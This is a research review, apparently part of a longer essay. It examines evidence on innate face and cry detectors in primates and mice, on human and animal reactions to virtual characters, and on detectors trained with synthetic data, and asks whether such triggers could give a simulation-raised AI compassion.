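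### The proposed shortcut

The proposed route runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, then through the pulvinar (part of the thalamus) to the amygdala, where a learned assessor could use the signal. It would carry a blurry image, enough to detect a face but not to recognize whose it is. Much of the case for this route comes from blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, but still react to things they aren't aware of seeing.

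In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques photographs of human faces, simple shapes, and bright ovals with three dark blobs, like those that attract newborn babies. They recorded 605 neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus, and 216 responded to the pictures. Responses to the ovals began after about 28 milliseconds on average, compared with about 50 for the photographs. Blurring the pictures did not weaken the responses, but cutting the pictures up and rearranging the pieces delayed the responses.

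This looks like a crude detector of face layout that would work well on simple graphics. The responses to the photographs may have been slower because the photographs were much dimmer than the drawings. But brightness can't be the whole explanation, because the simple shapes were as bright as the blobs and also got slower responses.

A larger problem is that the monkeys had spent about 11 months learning a task with similar pictures. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020), from the same laboratory, set out to test whether the colliculus is an innate face detector. But speed is poor evidence of innateness, because practice can also make a response fast.

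### A preference for faces within 50 milliseconds

The most careful recordings come from a laboratory at the US National Eye Institute. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024), Yu, Katz and colleagues showed two macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruits and vegetables, and manufactured objects. Each picture appeared off to one side while the monkey looked at the center of the screen. The five groups matched in contrast, size and the amount of fine and coarse detail, so a neuron that simply responded more strongly to high contrast would not have seemed to prefer faces.

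The 222 neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appeared. By 60 milliseconds, about half of them distinguished between the groups, and nearly all of these responded most to faces. After 110 milliseconds, close to 80% distinguished between the groups, but about equal numbers of these responded most to faces, to fruit and to manufactured objects.

The early preference can't have come from the face regions of the temporal cortex, which learn to recognize individual faces, because those regions respond too late. In *Face-related activity in superior colliculus and temporal cortex of primates* (2024), the same group recorded from the colliculus and the temporal cortex in one monkey. The typical neuron in the colliculus showed its preference after about 40 milliseconds. In the temporal cortex, this took 79 milliseconds for pictures at the center of gaze and 93 for pictures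 off to the side.

Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether the monkey was seeing a face. It was right 80% of the time at 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100. Suppose such a signal labels examples for a learned assessor, with the same error rate for faces and other things, and one view in ten contains a face. In a thousand views, the 60-millisecond signal would correctly label 80 faces but also label 180 other things as faces. The 100-millisecond signal would correctly label 92 faces and mislabel 72 other things. The whole colliculus may do better than a sample of its neurons. But the later signal may also owe some of its accuracy to higher areas of the cortex, which would make it a less independent source of labels.

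Using the early signal, from 40 to 80 milliseconds, the classifier was also poor at telling upright faces from inverted ones. It was right 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A template with two eyes above a mouth should respond quite differently to an upside-down face, so the neurons may be responding to something other than that layout. The classifier was somewhat better at telling monkey faces from human ones, at 69%.

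Compassion also requires some sign of how the other individual feels. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that 10–15% of neurons in the colliculus changed their response with facial expression, after about 50 milliseconds. Most of these neurons responded best to threatening or fearful faces. This is evidence for a fast trigger for danger, but weaker evidence for one that responds to another animal's suffering.

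### Silencing the route through the cortex

In primates, most signals from the eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex. Yu and colleagues injected this relay with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and kept recording from the colliculus. If the colliculus got its face signal directly from the retina, the signal should have persisted.

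The face signal disappeared, along with nearly all the other visual responses of the 114 recorded neurons. The monkeys also failed to look at 90% of the targets in the affected part of their view, up from 13% before the injection. Since there is no known direct connection from the relay to the colliculus in primates, Yu and colleagues concluded that the face signal most likely came through the primary visual cortex.

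A published reply, *Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input...*, offered two reasons to doubt this. First, blindsight suggests that the colliculus can help detect faces without the primary visual cortex. Second, the two halves of the colliculus inhibit each other, so when one half loses its support from the cortex, the other may suppress it (the Sprague effect). The direct signal from the retina might then still arrive but fail to make the neurons fire.

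In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) tested the second explanation by silencing the opposite half of the colliculus as well. The visual responses did not come back. The neurons could still fire, as they did when the monkeys moved their eyes. On average, silencing the relay cut visual responses by 98%, from 43 spikes a second to less than one. With the relay silenced, the neurons responded no better to moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct connection from the retina better than still pictures do.

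Katz and colleagues then silenced parts of the primary visual cortex, creating a blind area. Responses in the colliculus fell by 95% in a session where the picture lay entirely inside the blind area, by 78% when it was only partly inside, and by 11% when it was mostly outside. These results make the cortical route hard to dispute in awake adult monkeys, although they come from very few animals. They also weaken the case that Nguyen's short response times indicate a direct route, because Katz and colleagues saw activity begin about 30 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and that activity also depended on the relay.

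Blindsight may develop only as the brain reorganizes over weeks or months, whereas muscimol acts immediately. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* supports this explanation with evidence from two monkeys, which rarely looked correctly at targets that appeared unpredictably in the blind area three to four weeks after damage to the primary visual cortex. A direct route that becomes useful after an injury may contribute little in a healthy adult.

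### Whether the detector is still separate

The result contradicts what Byrnes expected. He knew that the colliculus receives input from the visual cortex, but thought it didn't use this input to detect faces or snakes. He had also argued by elimination that the innate snake detector must be in the colliculus, since a cortex that learns from scratch can't contain one. That argument is less convincing if the colliculus depends on the cortex for almost all its visual input.

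One defense of Byrnes's view is his distrust of the methods in this literature. He called the papers on where the brain detects snakes "a mess", and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he allows that the detectors may be partly or wholly in the parabigeminal nucleus, next to the colliculus. His distrust seems justified for recordings from monkeys that had trained for months on the test pictures. But the same doubts apply at least as much to the early evidence for his view as to the newer experiments, which have better controls.

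A better defense is that the primary visual cortex may be consistent enough across brains for a detector to rely on. It mainly represents edges at particular places and angles. Cannell points out that artificial networks learn similar edge detectors with or without labels, so this stage probably develops in much the same way in every brain. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of this stage and found that a weighted sum of the edge signals could distinguish faces from other things about 80% of the time. A similar model of the relay did much worse. A face detector might therefore need only one set of connections beyond the primary visual cortex.

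The model doesn't show how a real brain would set those connections. A computer learned the model's weights from labeled pictures, much as a learned assessor would learn them. The genome could connect each part of the colliculus to the matching part of the visual map, but it probably can't specify in advance which cell in that part will respond to which angle. Cannell recalls reading that spontaneous activity in the womb trains the visual cortex on simple face-like patterns, which might help. Otherwise, the fast face detector could be partly learned.

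A detector that relies on early visual areas might still keep the most important protection, which is that reward can't easily corrupt it. Byrnes argues that reward should not directly train these areas, because an animal that found ocean views rewarding would start to see them everywhere. He thinks they learn to predict their input instead. The detector could still change if the animal's surroundings changed. In a similar AI, a simulated upbringing would shape part of the trigger as well as the assessors. The effect might be small, since rendered and real scenes both contain edges, and engineers could avoid it by giving the trigger its own fixed filters.

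This may be why the finding matters less for AI than for the theory of the brain. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to do list*, Byrnes included reverse-engineering the colliculus among the projects he hoped somebody would take up. He deleted it in September 2026 because he thought the parts he didn't already understand well enough wouldn't help with AI safety.

The direct route could also matter early in life and fade later. Katz and colleagues suggest that the retina's connections to the colliculus may mainly help build its map of the visual field during development. If they also carried a face signal in newborns, the cortex could take over later, much as Cannell expects a learned model to replace its proxy. The monkey results are weak evidence about chicks, because in most vertebrates the colliculus or its equivalent gets most of its visual input straight from the retina, whereas in primates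 only about 5–10% of the cells that carry signals out of the eye connect to it directly.

Recordings from newborn monkeys, or from monkeys raised without seeing faces, as Arcaro and Livingstone's were, would be much more informative. A fast preference for faces in such animals would be strong evidence that it doesn't have to be learned by seeing faces. Researchers would still need to find out what the signal does. Yu and colleagues suggest that it turns the eyes toward a face so that the cortex can examine it. That would help an animal learn about faces, but in Byrnes's theory the signal must also train an assessor.

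### Crying babies and calling pups

The evidence on cries raises the same problem of prior experience. *Ready for action* (Parsons, Young and colleagues, 2013) reports recordings from the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps control urgent, survival-related behavior. The recordings came from four adults who already had electrodes there for deep brain stimulation. Infant vocalizations produced a distinctive response there, so the human midbrain does seem to process them differently from other sounds.

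However, these electrodes pick up the combined activity of many cells, and some of that activity may reflect signals from other regions. The periaqueductal gray is also better known for producing reactions than for recognizing sounds. It may be responding to a detector elsewhere in the brain, or to a learned prediction that a baby is crying.

*Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Infant and adult cries produced different responses in auditory, emotional and motor areas of the cortex after 100–200 milliseconds. The listeners were not parents, so the paper presents this difference as a possible sign of a universal instinct. But people without children have usually heard babies cry, and learned recognition of a face is already under way in the monkey cortex by 100 milliseconds, so a learned assessor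 could produce the same result.

Researchers can control a mouse's experience much more closely. Pups make ultrasonic calls when away from the nest, and mothers fetch them. According to *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, a recording of the calls is enough to bring a mother to the source of the sound. Females that have never had pups usually don't fetch them reliably, but they can become very good at it after living with a mother and her litter for several days. So the call alone does not reliably set off the full behavior in an inexperienced adult.

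Part of the response could still be inborn. *Genetic tagging of active neurons in auditory cortex reveals maternal plasticity* notes that high-pitched sounds cause only weak activity in the mouse's brainstem but take up a disproportionate share of the auditory system from the inferior colliculus, the midbrain's hearing center, upward. This might give a young mouse a crude bias toward sounds in the range of pup calls. Experience seems to refine this bias, since mothers have many more cortical neurons that respond to the calls.

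*Adult Plasticity in the Subcortical Auditory Pathway of the Maternal Mouse* suggests that caring for pups also alters how hearing centers below the cortex process sound. *Familiarity with social sounds alters c-Fos expression in auditory cortex* examined the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that affects learning in sensory areas. When females heard pup calls, its activity was highest in those that had both experience with pups and the hormone estradiol, and in those that had neither.

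The genome could easily specify a hormone's effect, and such a hormone might strengthen a trigger when an animal has young to look after. The effect of experience is harder to explain if the trigger is fixed. A defender of Byrnes's theory could reply that the steering subsystem receives predictions from the learned assessors, so a brainstem nucleus can change its response even if the original trigger stays the same. To test this, researchers would have to find the trigger itself and record from it before and after a female's first contact with pups.

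*Hearing Vocalizations during First Social Experience with Pups Increase Bdnf Transcription* suggests how innate and learned responses could work together. Some cues from infants may work without experience, while responses to others change as an animal cares for its young. A female might therefore learn what a pup's calls mean from its smell or touch, much as a newborn seems to learn its mother's face with the help of her voice. If concern for a crying child develops this way, a simulated upbringing would need to include the cue that the learning depends on, and smell and touch are much harder to simulate than sound.

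## Experiments on how people and animals react to rendered beings

A rendered person has no smell and usually can't be touched, but experiments can show whether a face and voice are enough to set off social reactions. The people and animals in these experiments grew up among real companions and met artificial ones later, whereas an AI leaving a simulation would do the reverse. The results are therefore most relevant to whether triggers copied from humans would fire during a simulated upbringing. They also don't show where the reaction comes from, because an adult's response to a rendered face could come from an innate trigger or from an assessor trained on years of real faces.

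### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this. In one version, 65% of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues repeated the procedure with a computer-generated woman called the Learner. They were more interested in whether people would treat her as real than in obedience.

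Each participant sat at a desk with a shock machine, surrounded by projection screens. Through stereo glasses, they saw the Learner at life size behind a window. They read her a cue word and four possible answers, and whenever she got it wrong they had to turn up the voltage and press a button. For 23 participants, she stayed visible, showed more and more discomfort, and shouted that she wanted to stop. Another 11 saw her for a few seconds before the window closed, after which she answered only in text and never protested. All the participants knew she was a computer character.

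Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 people in the visible group stopped early, although three of these left out only the last shock. Twelve people in the visible group said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. Five of the twelve knew Milgram's work well, which may have influenced them.

Skin conductance, which rises as people become aroused and sweat, was similar in the two groups for the early shocks but higher in the visible group for the later ones. The visible group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 74 early in the test and 78 at the end. The text group's rose from 78 to 82, then fell to 79. Both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so movement and noise can't explain the difference.

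Participants' delays in giving shocks are harder to dismiss as the kind of excitement people feel at a film. Near the end, the Learner stopped answering, and in the visible condition she stared at the participant. The rules required participants to treat silence as a wrong answer. Those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before going on to the shock, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again. Two participants later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) found that 40 people in a similar simulation stressed the correct word more than a control group of 20 did.

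Slater and colleagues distinguish participants' explicit knowledge that nobody was suffering from their implicit knowledge that they were hurting someone. In Byrnes's terms, a learned assessor can take the explicit knowledge as input, but an innate trigger can't. This would fit what some participants said, that they could continue only by repeatedly reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

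The graphics were too crude for anyone to mistake the Learner for a real person. In a pilot test, three people saw a Learner who never showed discomfort, but one of them thought they saw signs of it anyway. If an AI's triggers were as easy to set off, its simulated companions wouldn't have to look very realistic.

However, the text group went without the Learner's face, voice and protests, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Written protests might have had much the same effect. A real experimenter also sat beside each participant, and some of the stress may have been embarrassment about seeming cruel in front of him. Of the 23 participants who could see the Learner, 17 gave every shock, which shows that people can react strongly to suffering and still do what they are told. It doesn't show that a rendered victim is easier to hurt, since most of Milgram's volunteers also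 continued when they thought the victim was real.

Some critics think the reaction is strong enough to be an ethical problem in itself. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, quotes one who called the virtual experiment "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature".

### Triangles, robots and cloned voices

Even simple moving shapes can make people think about characters and motives. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. They asked 34 of the students simply to describe it, and only one did so almost entirely in geometric terms. The rest described living beings that chased, fought and hid from one another.

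One explanation is that self-propelled movement sets off an innate trigger, like the one that seems to attract newly hatched chicks. Or the students may have used what they had learned about people to make sense of a confusing film. Byrnes prefers the second kind of explanation for the appeal of stick figures. He believes that they make us think about other people, which is rewarding in itself, as gossip is, and that they don't set off the brainstem's detectors directly. Under either explanation, a student can describe a triangle as a bully without caring what happens to its victim.

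Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues came closer to measuring concern. In 2013, they showed volunteers videos of a person petting or mistreating a toy dinosaur robot. The mistreatment made viewers more physiologically aroused and left them in a worse mood. In a brain-imaging experiment the next year, 14 people watched someone treat a woman, a robot and a box affectionately or violently. Watching affection toward the robot and the woman produced similar activity in brain areas involved in emotion, but the responses to violence suggested more concern for the woman.

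A simulated upbringing could have the same problem if the AI's triggers responded only weakly to rendered suffering, because its assessors would learn to predict a weak signal. Engineers could strengthen the signal during the upbringing, but they would then have to decide whether to weaken it again at release. The experiment doesn't show why the response to the robot was weaker, because the viewers knew it was a machine and it also looked nothing like a person.

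People can feel concern for an artificial being that has no body. *Social drives 1* gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. LaMDA communicated in text, so it had no face or voice for an innate trigger to detect. His concern must have come through learned concepts, much as the word "spider" can frighten people. This is another reason to interpret the text group in the virtual Milgram experiment carefully, since its Learner wrote nothing to suggest that she had feelings.

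Synthetic faces and voices have become much more realistic since 2006. In a 2025 experiment by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of AI-cloned voices and 62% of real recordings to be human. Katie Gray and colleagues reported the same year that people with ordinary face-recognition ability correctly identified about 31% of AI-generated faces, which is worse than guessing.

These experiments measured people's deliberate judgments about what was fake, not their automatic reactions. But if people can't tell real from fake by careful inspection, a detector that responds to a few blobs or the rough sound of a voice probably can't either. So a trigger tuned on real people would probably also fire on still faces and short recordings of this quality. A simulated companion would be much harder to get right, because it would also have to move, respond and stay convincing for years.

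### The uncanny valley in monkeys

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that making a figure more realistic doesn't always bring people's reactions closer to normal. Princeton University's *Like humans, monkeys fall into the 'uncanny valley'* (2009) explains that people enjoy looking at dolls and cartoon figures, but an image that is close to human and still clearly wrong can cause revulsion. On a graph of liking against human likeness, the curve rises, drops into a valley just before full realism, and rises again for real people.

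Shawn Steckenfinger and Asif Ghazanfar at Princeton looked for the uncanny valley in monkeys, whose reactions could not have been shaped by films about robots. In *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley* (2009), they showed five long-tailed macaques real monkey faces and two kinds of synthetic face. The monkeys looked least at the more realistic synthetic face. But the less realistic one was gray with red pupils, so it may have attracted attention just because it was odd. *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar* (2020) raises this problem and reports that a more carefully made virtual head produced no uncanny valley in long-tailed or rhesus macaques.

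Siebert, Taubert and colleagues (2020) ran a more informative experiment in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions*. They built a virtual monkey head from MRI scans and animated it with the recorded facial movements of real monkeys. Then they made cruder versions by removing the fur, then the color, and finally the surface, which left only a wireframe. Eight rhesus macaques watched two-second clips of each version and of a real monkey. Three of them made clear facial expressions at the screen.

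| Face on the screen | Median number of times the gaze settled on the face | Reactions of the three expressive monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Wireframe | 5.25 | Usually none |
| Gray, no fur | 4.50 | Weaker than to the real monkey |
| Colored, no fur | 4.65 | Most fear grins |
| Full avatar with fur | 5.05 | Frequent friendly lip smacking |
| Real monkey | 5.24 | Frequent friendly lip smacking |

The monkeys looked at the wireframe and the real monkey almost equally often, but they greeted only the real one. Looking is therefore a poor measure of whether a trigger for members of their own species has fired. Siebert and colleagues suggest that the monkeys didn't take the wireframe for a monkey. By the same reasoning, a fear grin at the furless face suggests that they recognized it as a monkey and found something wrong with it. The trigger may therefore fire on faces in the uncanny valley.

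The dip is also quite small, with median looking time only about 7% lower for the furless face than for the wireframe. Martini, Bognár and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception*, found a similar dip with whole bodies. Eight macaques looked least often at a gray avatar, and there was no detectable difference between how they looked at the best avatar and at real video. But each look at the gray avatar lasted longer. Longer looks leave time for fewer of them in a clip of fixed length, so the low count may partly reflect close inspection rather than avoidance.

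In *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*, Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022) kept the fur and natural coloring in every version of the face, and the valley mostly disappeared. Their eleven rhesus macaques looked about equally often at faces at all five levels of realism. The data showed a few hints of a dip, such as more glances away from the most realistic artificial face, but no consistent pattern. Expressions still affected the monkeys' gaze, and bared teeth drew it to the mouth whether the face was real or artificial.

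Carp and colleagues point out that the experiments that found an uncanny valley included gray faces, while those that didn't kept more natural coloring. They add that experiments on people disagree in much the same way. The reaction seems to depend on particular errors that artists can correct, such as bare skin where there should be fur, and probably not on near-realism itself.

The age at which the uncanny valley appears might show whether it has to be learned. Siebert and colleagues cite a 2012 study by David Lewkowicz and Ghazanfar in which infants avoided an uncanny avatar at 12 months but not at 6. Another group found no such reaction to robots in children under nine years old. Siebert and colleagues argue that a late start doesn't rule out an inherited basis, since babies can't walk at first either. That is true, but a baby needs to know what faces normally look like before it can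 notice a flaw in one, so experience probably plays a large part.

### Why a dip makes tuning harder

If there is an uncanny valley, a trigger could fire less often on nearly realistic characters than on either cartoons or real people. Suppose a trigger tuned on photographs fires on 70% of cartoon characters, 30% of nearly realistic characters and 95% of real people. An assessor trained on every encounter with the nearly realistic characters would learn to output about 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the cartoons, so an expensive improvement to the graphics would have cut the AI's response to the characters by more than half. Engineers would have to test the trigger on the exact characters they planned to use, because they couldn't estimate its firing rate from results for cruder and more realistic ones.

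It would also help to know why the response had dropped. If the furless monkey set off two detectors, one for monkeys and one for something wrong, the visible reaction would depend on both. For example, if the wireframe produced a face signal of 0.2 and no alarm, and the furless head produced a face signal of 0.8 and an alarm of 0.6, subtracting the alarm would give a net response of 0.2 in both cases. But an AI raised among wireframes would learn little about people, while one raised among furless heads would learn that the heads are frightening. Engineers who recorded only the net response couldn't tell which was happening. They could record the two signals separately or build the AI without the alarm.

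Where the uncanny valley lies could also depend on upbringing. A child who has seen only real faces notices skin that is too smooth. An AI that had seen only smooth faces might instead notice pores, wrinkles and uneven teeth, and find real people uncanny. Disliking the sight of people would be a worse problem than failing to detect them. In a discussion of *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that someone who repeatedly causes us unpleasant feelings starts to seem like an enemy. In his model, that would turn sympathy for the person into pleasure at their suffering.

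No experiment has tested this directly, but the chicks that fled from an unfamiliar shape on a screen make it somewhat more plausible. Developers could reduce the risk by varying the simulated characters' skin, lighting and even rendering errors, so that the AI doesn't form a narrow idea of what a normal face looks like.

### Cries that work across species

Artists design virtual characters to appeal to people, so it is less surprising that people respond to them. Animals that respond to the distress calls of other species, such as deer that respond to seals, are a better test of how broad a trigger can be, because those calls are not aimed at them.

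In a study published in 2014, Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede played recordings of infant distress calls to wild mule deer and white-tailed deer. The calls came from marmots, seals, cats, bats, humans and other mammals. Mothers approached the loudspeaker if the pitch was within the range they respond to in fawn calls. Calls outside that range could also attract them once Lingle and Riede had shifted the pitch into it.

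This suggests a detector that responds only within a certain pitch range but is unaffected by most other differences between a fawn's cry and a baby seal's. Such a trigger might fire on a very artificial cry within that range and fail to fire on a natural one outside it. If all the children in a simulation had similar voices, engineers could easily tune a trigger to the wrong range without noticing. They could find the mistake with little effort by copying the deer experiment and shifting the pitch of real recordings up and down until the trigger stopped firing.

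The mothers had presumably heard fawns before, so the experiment doesn't show that the response is innate. They may have learned what a fawn's cry sounds like and then responded to too wide a range of cries. This would also be encouraging for the engineers, because it would mean a learned response can extend to callers the animal has never met.

In 2023, Julie Thévenet and colleagues played the cries of human, chimpanzee and bonobo babies to Nile crocodiles at a zoo, and many of the crocodiles moved toward the loudspeakers. The crocodiles responded more to cries with acoustic signs of greater distress, especially the roughness that appears when a voice is under strain. Human listeners relied more on pitch and overestimated the distress of the bonobos, whose voices are naturally high-pitched.

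The crocodiles were probably looking for a meal, but some of the females may have been responding as mothers, since crocodiles care for their young. Both responses might rely on much the same distress detector, so testing an AI's detector for suffering wouldn't show what suffering would motivate the AI to do.

### How people might stop reacting to pictures

Most adults can see a photograph of a stranger without feeling that someone is there. Byrnes thinks this indifference is learned. He imagines someone from a culture without realistic pictures, who has seen realistic faces only on living people and in dim reflections in puddles. He expects this person to find their first photograph mesmerizing and creepy because it would seem alive.

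In his account, a photograph by default triggers the sense of being with another person, either through the hardwired detectors or through learned models that generalize from them. People lose this reaction after seeing many pictures when nothing else suggests that someone is there, for example when they are calm and nobody responds to them. He compares this to exposure therapy for a fear of heights.

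Byrnes also speculates about how this idea might apply to whole societies in the ancient Near East. He draws on a 1976 book by the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued that statues there helped people hear the voices of their gods. Jaynes pointed to statues with unusually large eyes, and to later monuments that showed an empty pedestal where an older one would have shown the god. Byrnes rejects Jaynes's larger claim that people in these cultures were automatons controlled by hallucinated voices, and says he can't judge how fairly Jaynes reported the archaeology. But he suggests that if the change did happen, people may have become used to images, perhaps because cities grew or writing spread. The idols would then have stopped feeling alive, and people would have concluded that the gods had gone to heaven.

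This is speculation built on another writer's disputed reading of the evidence. An empty pedestal could reflect a change in theology or a shortage of sculptors, and we can't measure how the Hittites felt in front of statues. An experiment on eight macaques by Siebert and colleagues provides some more direct evidence. Four of the monkeys made no facial expressions at any of the videos, and three of these had a long history of experiments with pictures of monkeys. The three that did react had never seen faces in an experiment before, and two of them stopped reacting after the first block of trials. The sample is tiny, and the expressive monkeys were also dominant ones, which tend to greet others more readily. Still, the results are roughly what we would expect if animals get used to images that never respond.

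A simulated upbringing would have to avoid desensitizing the AI. If Byrnes is right about how people become desensitized, characters that answer the AI, help it and get in its way should sustain its reactions better than recorded video, because they keep giving it other evidence that someone is there. The virtual Milgram experiment is consistent with this, since the Learner looked at the participants and seemed to be affected by what they did.

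### Inferring from one direction to the other

People's responses to a crude virtual woman are weak evidence that an AI raised with crude virtual people would respond to real ones. One reason is that animators fit a rendered face to the human detector by adjusting it until it looks right to human eyes, but nobody can adjust real people to suit a detector that developed on cartoons.

Transfer from real faces to rendered ones also depends on different features than transfer from rendered faces to real ones. People respond to rendered faces that lack fine skin texture, so the human detector apparently needs only the layout of eyes and mouth, or something like it. The human experiments don't show whether a detector tuned on rendered faces would also use that layout or rely on some artifact of the graphics.

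This is a reason to copy the human detector where possible, instead of fitting a new one to the simulation's characters. The human version already works on real people, and these experiments suggest that it would work on many rendered ones too. But it is hard to find out what to copy. Slater's participants were adults, so their reactions may have come largely from assessors that had learned from real people for decades, whereas an AI at the start of its simulated childhood would have only its triggers.

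Even a perfect copy would have to keep working for much longer than anyone has tested. The question-and-answer part of the virtual Milgram experiment lasted about ten minutes, while the AI's upbringing would last the equivalent of years. The AI would need to react to its ten-thousandth rendered face as well as it did to its first.

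## Engineering tests of detectors trained on synthetic people

Engineers who can't find out exactly what the human face detector responds to could instead train a detector on rendered people and test it on photographs of real ones. Computer-vision researchers often do this because rendered images come with perfect labels and don't require anyone's consent. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether a trigger tuned in a simulation would fire on real people. The results are good for faces and bodies and noticeably worse for cries. Experiments on pain have mostly combined synthetic faces with real ones, so they don't show how well synthetic faces would work alone.

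### Faces

In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) rendered 100,000 faces at Microsoft. Their work challenged many researchers' assumption that rendered faces could supplement photographs but not replace them. They built a model of head shapes from 3D scans of 511 people and used it to generate new heads. Each head got a random expression, skin texture, hairstyle, outfit and background.

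Researchers used rendered faces to train one network to find 68 landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, and another to label each pixel as skin, nose, lip and so on. They tested both on real photographs and compared them with the same networks trained on real photographs. The landmark network was more accurate when trained on rendered faces. On a set of difficult photographs, its average error was 4.9% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, compared with 5.8% after training on real faces.

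The network trained on rendered faces labeled pixels about as accurately as the one trained on photographs. Its F1 score was 92.0 against 91.6 on one test set, and 90.1 against 90.9 on another. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and 100 is perfect.) The first set has only 2,000 real training images and the second about 18,000, so part of the advantage of rendering may be that it produces more pictures.

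A trigger has to detect whether a face is present, which these tests didn't measure. Wood and colleagues cropped each photograph around the face before giving it to the network, so the results don't give a rate of misses or false alarms. But a network can hardly place the corners of a real eye correctly without responding to the eye, so a trigger built on the same learned features would probably fire on most real faces.

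*DAViD* (Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole people. It trained models only on rendered people to estimate depth and surface orientation and to separate a person from the background. The 300,000 training images were divided equally between faces, upper bodies and full bodies. The paper reports that the models were no less accurate on real images than much larger models. Separating a person from the background is closer to what a trigger needs, since the network has to identify which pixels belong to somebody. However, the larger models also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rendering as well as the 2021 experiment did.

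### Bodies in motion

Byrnes also expects an innate trigger to use gait. For *BEDLAM2.0*, Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025) rendered more than 27,000 videos of people walking, gesturing and doing yoga, with over 4,000 body shapes and movements recorded from real people. They used the videos to train models that reconstruct a person's posture and path through space.

Two leading models of this kind were originally trained on real video and an earlier rendered collection, BEDLAM. Tesch and colleagues retrained them on only the old and new rendered videos, and both improved on real footage. On one real test set, the error in locating the body's joints fell from 217 to 194 millimeters for one model and from 277 to 273 for the other. Better rendering more than made up for leaving out real video, but the retrained models also saw more rendered people than before, so the result doesn't show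 that real video is useless.

Much of the improvement probably came from variety. Everyone in the first collection was barefoot, and its heaviest characters had clothes only painted onto their skin. The new collection has shoes, outfits in ten sizes, better hair and cameras that shake as if handheld. Training a single-image model on the new collection instead of the old one reduced its error on the same test set from 89 to 75 millimeters.

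In the old collection of videos, some characters sat on invisible chairs or climbed invisible stairs. Tesch and colleagues left these physically impossible movements out of the new collection to make it more realistic, but models trained on it were less accurate at following real people on real stairs, apparently because unrealistic examples of climbing are better for training a detector than no examples.

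A trigger could have the same problem with people its designers forgot. Neither collection includes children, amputees, people with severe scoliosis, or anyone who uses a cane or a walker. The faces don't move, and there is no sound. A trigger trained on these videos might still work on children, but the good results on adults aren't much evidence that it would. This gap matters because children and injured people are among those who would most need an AI's compassion.

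Partly hidden bodies are better represented. In a sample of the new images, about one in eight had more than a fifth of the body hidden or out of frame. Wood and colleagues likewise added helmets, head scarves and masks to some of their faces. They show examples in which the network trained on rendered faces performs better with odd lighting and covered faces than the one trained on photographs. These examples are encouraging, but a few chosen pictures can't replace separate error rates for dark rooms, covered faces and different skin tones.

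### Cries

Cry detectors can lose much of their accuracy when they move from the laboratory to the home, even when all the babies are real. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes models trained on laboratory recordings of crying. Their F1 score was 65.6% on laboratory recordings but only 23.6% on home recordings. A different kind of model, trained on home recordings, reached 61.3%. Background noise is probably the cause of the drop. *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation* (2025) points out that home recordings also pick up parents talking, televisions and phones.

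A simulated home would have to include such sounds. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ICSD*, made 8,000 synthetic training clips by mixing recorded cries and snores into recorded household sounds, shifting the pitch and adding echo. A detector trained only on these clips had an F1 score of 0.986 on new synthetic clips but 0.746 on real ones. The same detector trained on about 650 real clips scored 0.810 on the real test clips. Training on both gave 0.812, so adding the synthetic clips barely improved the F1 score.

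The gap depends on the scoring method. The scores above count a detection only if it overlaps substantially with the actual cry or snore. When scored on each second of sound instead, the detector trained on synthetic clips did nearly as well as the one trained on real clips (0.841 against 0.852). It was probably noticing most of the sounds but marking their beginnings and ends badly. That could be good enough for a trigger that responds to distress, because it doesn't matter much if the AI's sympathy starts half a second late.

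Even so, this was an easy test of transfer. The synthetic clips used recordings of real babies' cries, more than half of them from the same collection of YouTube recordings as the real test clips. A detector trained only on computer-generated cries could do worse.

Liu and colleagues also found that their detector often mistook music, speech and noise for cries. They retrained it to recognize these sounds as separate categories, which raised its F1 score for real cries from 0.848 to 0.881. Its score on the synthetic clips fell slightly, from 0.988 to 0.985, so tests on synthetic clips alone would not have shown the improvement.

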